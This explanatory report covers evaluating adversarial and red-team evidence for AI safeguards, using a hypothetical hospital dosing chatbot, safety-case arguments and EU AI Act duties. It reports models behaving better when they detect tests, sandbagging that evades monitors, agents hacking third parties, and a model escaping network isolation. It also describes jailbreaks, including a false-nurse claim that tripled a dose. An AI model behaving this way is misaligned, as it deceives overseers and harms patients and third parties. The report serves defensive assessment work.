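AI models can sometimes distinguish a test from normal use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its clean results will overstate how safely it behaves outside the test.

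If a model recognised 90 percent of its tests and always behaved well in those, only 52 of 520 clean runs would be evidence of its normal behaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.57 percent to about 5.6 percent. If it recognised every test, the runs would set no upper bound.

Researchers can't yet reliably measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. They usually look for signs in the reasoning it writes before answering, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's measure of how often Astra reasons about being graded or monitored counts only this written reasoning. The company also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low count is therefore weaker evidence that Astra didn't recognise a test than it would have been for Sol.

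A related worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Models can do this when instructed to, and OpenAI found that Astra could do it without its monitors detecting it. By the time of its trends report, AISI had found no model sandbagging without instruction. That is somewhat reassuring, but the finding relies on the same kind of detection methods, which AISI found less accurate on harder tasks.

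Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks it is playing a hacking game may attack a real computer because it takes the computer for part of the game. In a separate exercise, AISI gave seven models access to the open internet during 122 runs of simulated hacking challenges. OpenAI notes that the agents' instructions did not explain how they could and could not use that access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties. AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test.

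These doubts apply mostly to tests of how a model chooses to behave. They apply less to a separate filter that only labels text as harmful or harmless, because it has little opportunity to act strategically. They therefore weaken a clean result for the hospital's dosing filter less than one for an agent that can place pharmacy orders.

### Why nobody knows how often clean results fail

All 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study broke, but that doesn't mean nearly all defences would, because the researchers chose well-known defences to cover a range of techniques rather than sampling at random. Across the field, failed attempts to break a well-known defence may also be harder to publish than successful ones.

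This kind of selection can badly distort the record. If researchers attacked 100 defences and broke 60, then published 80 percent of their successful attacks and 10 percent of their unsuccessful ones, readers would see 48 broken defences and 4 unbroken ones. About 92 percent of the defences in the published results would be broken, compared with 60 percent of all those attacked.

Companies have the opposite incentive, to publish clean results and withhold failures, as Arconic did with its cladding tests. An AI developer may also have a good security reason to keep a successful attack secret. Anthropic published several of its own failures, but other developers don't have to, and outsiders can't count the results they withhold.

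AISI's finding is less vulnerable to either bias because it covers every system whose safeguards AISI attacked, whatever the outcome. It still doesn't give a failure rate for clean results, since AISI did not start with a list of systems that had passed earlier tests. AISI's testers are also unusually skilled, and many real attackers would have given up sooner.

An independent body could estimate how often clean results fail by drawing a random sample of published claims about safeguards, giving the same attackers the same budget for each one, and committing in advance to publish every outcome. Until someone does this, an assessor can be confident that clean results sometimes fail and that those from fixed lists of attacks are especially fragile, but she can't put a percentage on the chance that a particular result will fail.

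### Harder to break, but not unbreakable

A safeguard is robust against a given attacker if that attacker can't get past it with the resources he has. It is harder to break if he still can, but needs more time, skill or money than before. The evidence for the best-defended systems mostly shows that they have become harder to break, not that they are robust. AISI's experts needed hours to get in, up from minutes, but they still succeeded. Anthropic's later versions had fewer high-risk flaws per query than its 2025 design, but testers found at least one in every version.

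The time AISI needed for an attack rose fortyfold, from only 10 minutes to 7 hours, but that improvement is still modest by the standards of certified smart cards. On the Common Criteria scale for attack potential, points for time start only after the first day, so both attacks score 0 for time. Even with 6 points for expertise, the 7-hour attack falls short of the 10 points that the lowest level requires. For Anthropic's 2025 design, testers took an average of 27 hours to find a universal jailbreak, which would score 7 if they were experts with ordinary equipment. Only the universal jailbreak against the second version, which took 100 hours, would reach 10.

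A successful attack may also leave the attacker with a less capable assistant. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two of the attacks that had beaten the classifiers, its score fell to 49 and 32.3 percent. They do not expect this protection to last, because the drop varied so much between attacks that somebody could probably find one that reduces the model's performance less.

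A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break is still useful, because it will deter most curious users and give a developer that monitors its traffic a chance to notice repeated attempts. It will not deter a well-funded criminal group, though, and it protects nobody once the expert has posted the method online. If the hospital's developer can show only that its chatbot is harder to break, the assessor needs to ask which attackers the added difficulty would deter, and for how long.

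## Arguments that cover attacks nobody ran

The hospital's testers have tried some attacks on the chatbot, and the developer wants an approval that also covers the attacks they haven't tried. The developer's safety case therefore needs to include a reason to think that the untested attacks would fail too, or would do little harm if they worked.

Developers can use several arguments to extend a safety claim from tested attacks to untested ones. Each argument relies on an assumption that more testing can't fully confirm, and the assessor should check that assumption first.

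### Proof over a defined set

A mathematical proof can cover every attack in a set, including attacks that nobody has tried. A well-known example concerns image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a limit on what such attacks can do.

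Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each one and has the classifier label them all. The most common label wins. A small change to the original picture shifts the whole collection of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a clear win. The largest change that the proof covers is:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the share of copies that get the winning label, and pB is the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker could reach that limit by changing 1,000 pixels by about 5 brightness levels each, on a scale of 0 to 255.

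Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from random samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, pA is at least 99.7 percent, with 95 percent confidence, and R rises to about 1.37. The theorem lets these random tests support a claim about deliberate attacks, which random tests normally can't do. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works inside.

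However, guaranteeing against larger changes lowers accuracy, even without an attack. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 49 percent of pictures against changes of up to 0.5 with one classifier, and for only 12 percent against changes of up to 3 with another. Without any attack, the first classifier was right 67 percent of the time and the second 44 percent.

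The proof is useless if the attacker can make changes outside the set it covers. Suppose the hospital used smoothing in a program that identifies pills from photographs. A sticker that alters 1,000 pixels by 100 levels each makes a change of about 12, far more than the proof covers.

An attacker can send a chatbot a completely new message, so he can get outside almost any set of inputs that an argument covers. The size of a change to the text also doesn't indicate how much the meaning changes. "Take 10 mg" and "Take 100 mg" differ by one character, while two requests for the same dangerous dose may have no words in common.

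Some narrower proofs about text are possible. Suppose a filter checks a message, then checks it again without the last word, then without the last two, and so on up to 20 words. It blocks the message if it flags any version. If the filter flags a harmful request when nothing is added to it, no attacker can get that request through by adding up to 20 words of gibberish at the end. But an attacker can still rephrase the request so that the filter doesn't detect it, and checking more versions makes the filter more likely to block a harmless message by mistake.

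*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that extended smoothing to sets of other shapes, as well as negative results about the method. The extensions did not give developers a usable description of everything an attacker might type. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic still used the results of attacks to support its claims about its classifiers, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-6 Astra's resistance to hidden instructions.

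### If a stronger tester failed

Developers of chatbots more often argue that if skilled testers with plenty of time and inside knowledge could not break the system, weaker attackers won't either. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to a hypothetical AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The assumed attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

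The developer hires testers with a record of evading safeguards and tells them how the safeguards work. It pays them large sums for successful attacks and makes sure they have no stake in the safeguards passing, such as shares in the company. Apart from routine patches, it doesn't train the safeguards on the testers' attacks, since the system might then resist only this team's attacks.

The argument can hold even if the testers partly succeed. The developer measures how long each tester takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and estimates how many novices would persist for that long. Suppose ten people a year try to cause the harm, and an attempt takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant. Four of them would persist for 30 days, but only one would persist for 50. If each person who finishes has a 10 percent chance of success, safeguards that add 20 days reduce the expected number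 of successes from 0.4 to 0.1 a year.

This comparison is between one tester and one novice, and a public chatbot has many attackers. Suppose a skilled tester has a 20 percent chance of breaking the chatbot in a week and a novice has a 1 percent chance. If 500 novices try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent

If that person posts the method, the other 499 no longer need any skill. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that no small team can draw out everything that the whole internet will after release.

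Clymer and colleagues respond by having testers continue after release and search social media and black markets for new methods, which they can buy with the money a novice might have. This is a good way to address published attacks, but it won't catch a method that circulates in a private group. It also makes the safety claim depend on work the developer has yet to do.

There are also different kinds of skill. A professional hacker is better than a nurse at almost every technical task, but the nurse may know how to make a request for a tripled dose sound routine. The hospital therefore needs testers who are at least as strong as the expected attackers in each relevant kind of knowledge. Even then, a tester may never think of a message that would succeed, despite being able to type it.

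Finally, testers may fail because the technique they needed had not yet been published. A developer may also find gaps in its tests sooner, once people start using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that behaved badly during limited internal use, in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The assessor should put an expiry date on any approval that relies on testers having failed.

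### If the system cannot do the harm

An inability argument doesn't depend on how good the attackers are. The developer switches off the safeguards, gives the system all reasonable help and shows that it still can't do the harm. Jailbreaks then don't matter, because they can only release abilities the system already has. A few hundred tests could therefore, in principle, cover every jailbreak, including those not yet invented. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a lack of ability as a core argument that a model doesn't need heightened safeguards against misuse.

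*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now AISI, sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer describes the ways a model could contribute to an attack and derives practice tasks from them. It then decides the test conditions and links each result to the claim it supports.

The claim that a system cannot cause a particular harm is most convincing when the design prevents it. Suppose the hospital used a model only to sort messages, and the surrounding software accepted only "dosing", "side effects" or "appointments" as output. An attacker could get a message sorted wrongly but could not use the model to write a prescription.

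A general-purpose language model can produce any text, so the developer has to infer what it can't do from the tests it fails. Suppose the model solves none of 50 practice hacking tasks, but solves 15 after someone gives it better software tools, lets it try each task a thousand times or trains it on examples. The first test underestimated what the model could be made to do. A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which is called sandbagging.

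The developer can reduce this risk by testing the model with those aids and requiring it to fail at tasks clearly easier than the harmful one, which leaves a margin. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that developers should assume, when setting their thresholds, that others will get more capability out of a model than the testers did.

The argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability can still fail as soon as the model is upgraded. GPT-6 Astra completed supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations, so nobody could now argue that it is unable to carry them out. The argument never applied to the hospital chatbot's dosing advice, because any model that can write the correct dose can write three times as much. The chatbot's developer would have to rely on safeguards, as in Clymer and colleagues' example.

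### Forecasting failures from smaller tests

A chatbot may respond safely to a message almost every time but give a dangerous answer once in a million tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures too rare to appear in a short test.

They estimate the chance of a harmful answer, p, for each test prompt, and look at the riskiest prompts. As the number of prompts grows, the worst of them gets worse in a fairly regular way, with −ln p following a power law. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it. In this made-up example, −ln p halves each time the number of prompts rises tenfold:

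| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Chance of a harmful answer to that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A developer that tested 1,000 prompts could measure the first two rows and forecast the others. It could measure the first row without generating nine million answers, because a language model normally calculates the probability of any particular text as it runs.

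Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (on a logarithmic scale), compared with about 250 for a simpler method. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time. About a third of the forecasts of the worst prompt were too low, which understates the danger.

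Those experiments mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful text, but a user could get the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the source changes, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model. Their deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than their tests. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts but have not shown it.

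The hospital could use this kind of forecast for accidents. If it tested 1,000 real patients' messages and expected 10,000 a week, a year of use would be 520 times the size of the test, which is within the range Jones and colleagues tried. It should allow for a large error. It should not apply the forecast to attackers, because they will look for a kind of message the sample doesn't contain.

### When a successful attack can do little harm

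The developer can also assume that an attack will succeed and design the product to limit the harm. The clearest example is in voting, where the 2021 US guidelines require software independence. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) explains that this means a software fault that changes the result of an election leaves a trace that people can detect. Without software independence, as *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) points out, nobody can trust the result more than they trust the software and its installation. Any doubt about the red team's work would then also apply to the election result.

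The usual solution is a paper ballot that the voter can check. Suppose a machine reports that one of two candidates won by 52 percent to 48. If the other candidate really won or tied, the machine must have given the winner at least 2 percent of the ballots wrongly. Officials who draw ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such error after 149 ballots:

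1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95

This works whether the cause was a programming mistake, a bribed technician or an attack nobody had imagined. After a red-team test, an attacker can choose a method the testers missed. Here, the attacker has to act before the officials draw their sample and can't control which ballots they pick.

The paper ballots are the weak point. An attacker who can add, remove or replace them can make them agree with a false count, and a voter who doesn't check her ballot won't notice that the machine has marked it wrongly. In *A Declaration of Software Independence*, Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) add that the means of detection must be legal and practical, and that false alarms must be limited, because otherwise people could discredit a sound election by claiming to have found errors.

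Detecting an error may not be enough to correct it. *SOBA* (2011) notes that software independence does not guarantee a way to correct the outcome without another election. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) calls a system strongly software independent if officials can both detect an error and correct the outcome without another election. If a system is software independent but not strongly so, an attacker who only wants to disrupt an election could still force a new one.

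The hospital could apply the same idea to pharmacy orders by putting a simple program between the chatbot and the pharmacy. The program would accept only a repeat of the patient's existing prescription, at the same dose and no earlier than it is due. The assessor could test the program by replacing the chatbot with a tester who sends whatever orders he likes. If none of his forbidden orders gets through, the assessor no longer needs to know how many ways there are to trick the chatbot into placing one.

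Everything then depends on the simple program, and attackers will look for a way around it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the July attack on the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that the company should not rely on sandboxing (closed test environments) alone to contain highly capable models. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how another OpenAI model got past its network isolation on 20 September through a configuration mistake. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

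### Repair before the harm is done

If an attack takes time to cause harm, the developer may be able to stop it partway. The argument works if:

time to detect the attack + time to stop it < time the attacker needs to cause the harm

Clymer and colleagues give the developer in their example one month to fix a safeguard or restrict access. To check whether that is fast enough, they simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, which makes all the safeguards useless. The risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable level, because a novice needs weeks or months to complete an attempt. They stress that the one-month limit is arbitrary, and they leave harms that happen quickly as an open problem.

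OpenAI has set much shorter deadlines for monitoring its own models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring raises a concern. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. IT之家 reports that a separate control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

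These times start when the monitoring detects something, so they don't cover attacks it misses. An assessor should ask for times measured from the start of the attack, in drills where staff don't know when the attack will come.

At 10,000 messages a week, the hospital's chatbot answers about 60 an hour, or 43,000 in 30 days. If someone posts a working attack and 1 in 100 messages then uses it, the chatbot will give about 430 dangerous answers during a 30-day repair, but on average fewer than one during a one-hour repair. Even an hour is too slow for the first patient, who may take the tablets within minutes. To protect that patient, the hospital would have to hold back risky answers until a pharmacist has read them.

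### A safety case for the hospital's chatbot

The developer can combine these arguments in one safety case and test it with eliminative argumentation. Engineers list every reason they can find to doubt a claim (these are called defeaters) and try to eliminate each one. A defeater can be a reason to think that the claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the evidence doesn't support the claim, for example because the tests were in English and the claim covers Spanish.

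Suppose the developer claims that, for the next six months, the risk of a patient receiving dangerous advice about opioid doses is acceptable, against attackers with ordinary patient accounts. It supports this with three narrower claims:

1. Attackers will rarely get the chatbot to write such advice.
2. If the chatbot does write it, a separate program will hold the answer for a pharmacist. The program holds any answer that mentions an opioid dose other than the one on the patient's prescription.
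3. If a dangerous answer gets past the program, staff will switch off all dosing answers within an hour of the first report.

| Defeater | Answer | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| On attempt 214, the chatbot believed a false claim to be a nurse and tripled a dose. It may do so again. | Only the hospital's login system can now identify staff. New testers tried other false identities and failed. The original attack stays in the test suite. | A later update could bring the fault back, so the approval lapses if the model changes. |
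| Two teams found no working attack after the repair, but they may have been too weak to find one. | Both teams found a flaw that the developer had planted in a copy of the chatbot. | Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. |
| Nobody attacked the chatbot in Spanish. | The developer assumes that every Spanish attack works. Spanish-speaking pharmacists wrote 300 dangerous answers, disguising the doses as well as they could, and the program held all 300. | An attacker may think of a disguise that the pharmacists did not. |

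The answer about Spanish is the most useful of the three because it doesn't depend on guessing how the chatbot would respond to attacks in Spanish. It depends instead on how well the program works, a narrower question that the developer still can't answer completely. The 300 held answers show with 95 percent confidence that the program's failure rate is below about 1 percent for answers of that kind. But an attacker who controls the chatbot can also choose its wording, and might get it to write "finish the packet", which contains no dose for the program to find.

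That attack would defeat the first two claims together. The assessor should not multiply the failure rates of the chatbot and the program to estimate how often both fail, because the attacker will look for attacks that beat both. If each failed on 1 percent of attacks, multiplying would give 1 attack in 10,000, which is correct only if the failures are independent. She should ask testers to attack the whole system and to count a success only when a dangerous answer reaches the patient. She should still record every failure of the chatbot itself.

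If the developer can't answer a defeater, it has to narrow the claim. For example, it could have the program hold every answer about opioids, whatever the wording, until a pharmacist has read it. This would take more of pharmacists' time, but the program would no longer need to recognise a disguised dose. It would still have to recognise that an answer is about opioids, which is easier if it holds all dosing answers to patients with an opioid prescription.

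### Criticism of safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Such an explanation can be persuasive and still be wrong. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from safety assurance, call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI.

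A common worry about safety cases is confirmation bias. The developer writes the case because it wants to release the product, so it is likely to accept favourable evidence too easily and look for excuses when a test goes badly, as Kingspan did with its fire tests. Listing defeaters helps only if somebody is willing to include the embarrassing ones.

OpenAI has proposed some protection against this in guidelines it published on 29 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, but not the model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

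The guidelines address several of the weak points above. Under them, developers should track whether a model recognises tests, and set a threshold beyond which training can't go ahead. They should also use versions of the model in training to attack its own sandbox, and store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them. According to the blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also require written dissents, in which people explain in advance how the training could go wrong, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

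Zvi welcomes the proposal but worries about the way it lists risks, and doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A dissent can add a risk to the list only if somebody has thought of that risk. In November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI then proposed a similar rule for the whole industry, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems.

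Outside reviewers are a stronger protection than internal dissent because they don't depend on the product being released. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which amounts to a search for defeaters.

Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims Apollo will examine. Two of them are that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour and that models haven't attempted it during internal use. Another is that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo should settle that one first, because failing to observe the behaviour is weak evidence of its absence if it would have gone unnoticed.

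OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Zvi considers the four organisations good choices but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. An assessor who relied on the published reports would have to treat each removal as a gap in the evidence.

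Critics also object that a safety case can look complete without showing how confident anyone should be in it. In Clymer and colleagues' example, "expert assessment" is the only evidence for several important claims, including the claim that the test requests represent what attackers would ask. They do calculate a level of risk, but call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They think it is generally better than having no model, and warn that developers who choose cautious values for every input may raise too many false alarms.

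Even rough figures can show that a case is weak. If an argument depends on five steps and the assessor is 95 percent confident in each, the chance that all five are correct is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, assuming her doubts about the steps are independent. Even if they aren't, the chance is at least 75 percent, because the chance that at least one step is wrong can't exceed five times 5 percent. The product may still be safe if a step is wrong, but the argument would no longer show it. To be 95 percent sure of the whole argument, the assessor needs about 99 percent confidence in each step, and few experts could justify that for a claim about attacks nobody has run.

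## What AI law asks of adversarial test evidence

The hospital's developer can choose whether to write a safety case, but if its chatbot counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the developer must manage the chatbot's risks, test it, keep a file of evidence and put it through conformity assessment. *Article 9* covers risk management and testing, *Article 15* covers robustness and cybersecurity, and *Annex IV* lists the contents of the technical file. *Article 43* and *Annex VII* set out who assesses the system and what powers they have.

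None of these five provisions mentions red teaming, so the developer and the assessor have to work out how much adversarial testing the general duties require.

### Which systems, and from when

The first high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

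| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | A notified body, or the developer itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as sorting job applications | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

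A chatbot that advises individual patients on their doses would probably be a medical device, and most such devices need assessment by a notified body. The hospital's chatbot therefore belongs in the last row. The Omnibus excludes AI used only for convenience or user assistance from the high-risk rules, unless a malfunction would endanger someone's health. That exception would matter if the chatbot were part of a larger product, such as the app for an insulin pump, and its developer tried to avoid the high-risk rules by calling it a convenience.

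The exact duties for medical devices aren't settled yet. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those areas.

A developer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without a new certificate, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives the developer a reason to avoid significant design changes. Suppose a tester finds attempt 214 in September 2028, and the proper repair is to rebuild how the chatbot checks who is asking. The rebuild could make the whole Act apply to the chatbot, while a small patch that blocks one phrase would not. Medical-device law would apply in both cases, so the hospital's patients would keep some protection.

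### Thresholds fixed before the test

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test a high-risk system before it goes on sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its intended purpose. The Act therefore allows some failures, but it doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, so the developer has to propose one and defend it.

Suppose the developer's threshold requires testers to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent of attacks from a stated collection produce dangerous advice. Testers can meet it with no failures in 299 independent attempts, one in 473, or two in 628. Any of the three plans is legitimate if the developer picks it before testing starts.

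It is not legitimate to switch plans halfway. If the chatbot really fails 1 percent of the time, it has a 5 percent chance of passing the first plan. Suppose the developer starts with that plan, sees one failure, and extends the run to 473 attempts. The chance of passing rises to about 7.6 percent:

0.99²⁹⁹ + (299 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹⁸) × 0.99¹⁷⁴ ≈ 0.076

Article 9 requires the developer to define the threshold and the number of attempts in advance, but doesn't require the developer to file them with anyone. The assessor should therefore ask for proof of when the developer set them.

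A threshold tied to the intended purpose can also fail to cover attacks, because attackers don't use the chatbot as intended. A chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in 10,000 ordinary messages might be acceptable for patients and still be easy to trick. Article 9 separately requires the developer to evaluate risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the assessor has good grounds to demand a second threshold for attacks.

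A developer that meets the threshold must still address any failure the tests found. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, so excellent results on antihistamines can't offset a danger of opioid overdoses. The developer must also remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible before turning to other controls and warnings. If a simple change would stop the chatbot from accepting false claims to be a nurse, the developer should make it even if attempt 214 was the only failure in 628.

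Article 9 covers "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", including those the developer never tested for. Spanish-speaking patients are foreseeable in most European hospitals, and so is any attack that researchers have already published. The developer would struggle to defend leaving either out of its tests. Article 9 doesn't require the developer to have tested for an attack that nobody has imagined, but risk management must continue for as long as the system is in use and take account of what monitoring reveals.

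The text is less clear about misuse, but a developer probably has to reduce the risks of misuse as well as evaluate them. One paragraph directs the developer's safety measures at risks from intended use, which are listed separately from the risks of misuse, so a developer could argue that it needn't do much about misuse. That argument is weak because a later paragraph requires the developer to reduce risks identified under both headings, and Article 15 also requires the chatbot to resist attacks.

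### How resilient a system has to be

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Where appropriate, the developer must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The article names several kinds:

- tampering with training data or with components that someone else has trained
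- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidential information
- flaws in the model itself

An instruction hidden in a discharge letter fits the second kind well. Attempt 214 is harder to classify. A patient who logs in with her own account and pretends to be a nurse is an authorised user, at least of the patient service, so a lawyer might say that she isn't an "unauthorised third party". The developer would still have to address her behaviour under Article 9 as foreseeable misuse. Which article applies makes little difference to the assessor, but the developer shouldn't be able to use the doubt to keep such attempts out of the test plan.

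The larger difficulty is that Article 15 doesn't describe the attacker. A Common Criteria certificate records the attack potential that a product withstood, while Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity without saying whether the system must withstand an amateur or a criminal group. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't have to set them. A finding that a system fails Article 15 therefore quickly leads to an argument about whether the attack was too difficult to count. The assessor can avoid that argument by making the developer write down its threat model before the tests.

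A finding that the system resisted all attacks has the same weakness, because it supports compliance only against attackers like the testers. The article's list does help the assessor spot missing findings, since it provides a minimum set of headings to look for. If the file has nothing on poisoned training data, the developer has to explain why such an attack isn't relevant to this chatbot.

An AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. According to the Omnibus preamble, this applies only to the extent that the maker's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the Article 15 requirements. The hospital's developer can't use this route if its chatbot is a medical device, because the Cyber Resilience Act leaves medical devices to their own legislation.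 The rule also doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so a company that uses it must still show how often its system gives wrong answers.

### A ban that depends on reproducible failures

The clearest legal test for a successful attack is in a different part of the Act, where the Omnibus adds a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

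If a system wasn't designed for this purpose, its developer breaks the ban only if two things are true. First, producing such material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification. Second, the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct observed or reported misuse.

These conditions separate kinds of failure that red-team reports often group together. If a tester gets a forbidden image once and can't repeat it, the result is worth investigating but is weak evidence of a breach, whereas a prompt that works about half the time is strong evidence. A tester who has to retrain the model before it complies has probably made a significant technical modification, so the result may not count against the original developer.

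The preamble also says that an adequate safeguard must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking account of foreseeable ways around it. The word "demonstrably" means the developer has to show that the safeguard meets this standard, which an empty test file can't do. The developer doesn't have to show that the safeguard is unbreakable. If somebody gets around it, what matters most under the law is whether the developer responds.

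Testing for such material raises its own legal problem because a successful test produces the material. The preamble therefore lists red teaming that checks compliance with the ban as an activity that national law may permit.

The same approach would suit dosing advice. The assessor could ask whether an attack on the chatbot is foreseeable, whether it is reproducible and whether it needs technical changes that an ordinary patient couldn't make. She would be able to answer these questions for attempt 214 within an hour. She should count attacks that succeed less often than the image rules require, because a dangerous answer that appears one time in fifty can still kill the patient who receives it.

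### What must go in the file

Annex IV requires the technical file to describe the test procedures and data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and other legal requirements. It also requires "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The developer must identify the version of the system, explain why the metrics are appropriate and describe the changes it has made to the system over its life.

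The word "all" is valuable because, under a rule like this one, leaving Arconic's report on its cassette panels out of the file would itself have been a breach. The signature also gives the authorities a person to question. A developer might still claim that a failed test concerned an earlier version, or that an outside firm's informal email was never a "report". The assessor should therefore ask for the logs as well, since they are harder to explain away.

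When adversarial tests find no failures, the logs let the assessor check how many attacks ran and how many timed out. The technical file must also describe foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk, so the assessor can compare the dangers the developer foresaw with those it tested for.

Annex IV covers the test procedures "used". Unlike NIST's 2007 voting paper, it has no heading for tests that the developer considered but didn't run, so the assessor would have to ask about the Spanish tests.

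Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. If the form turns out to cover test logs only briefly, an assessor will have to request the logs separately.

Another company may hold the most serious failed test results. The hospital's developer probably bought its language model, and the model's maker may know about attacks that the developer has never seen. Under the amended Act, the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the developer needs to comply. The Act doesn't specifically list the model maker's own red-teaming results, so the developer should use that agreement to get them.

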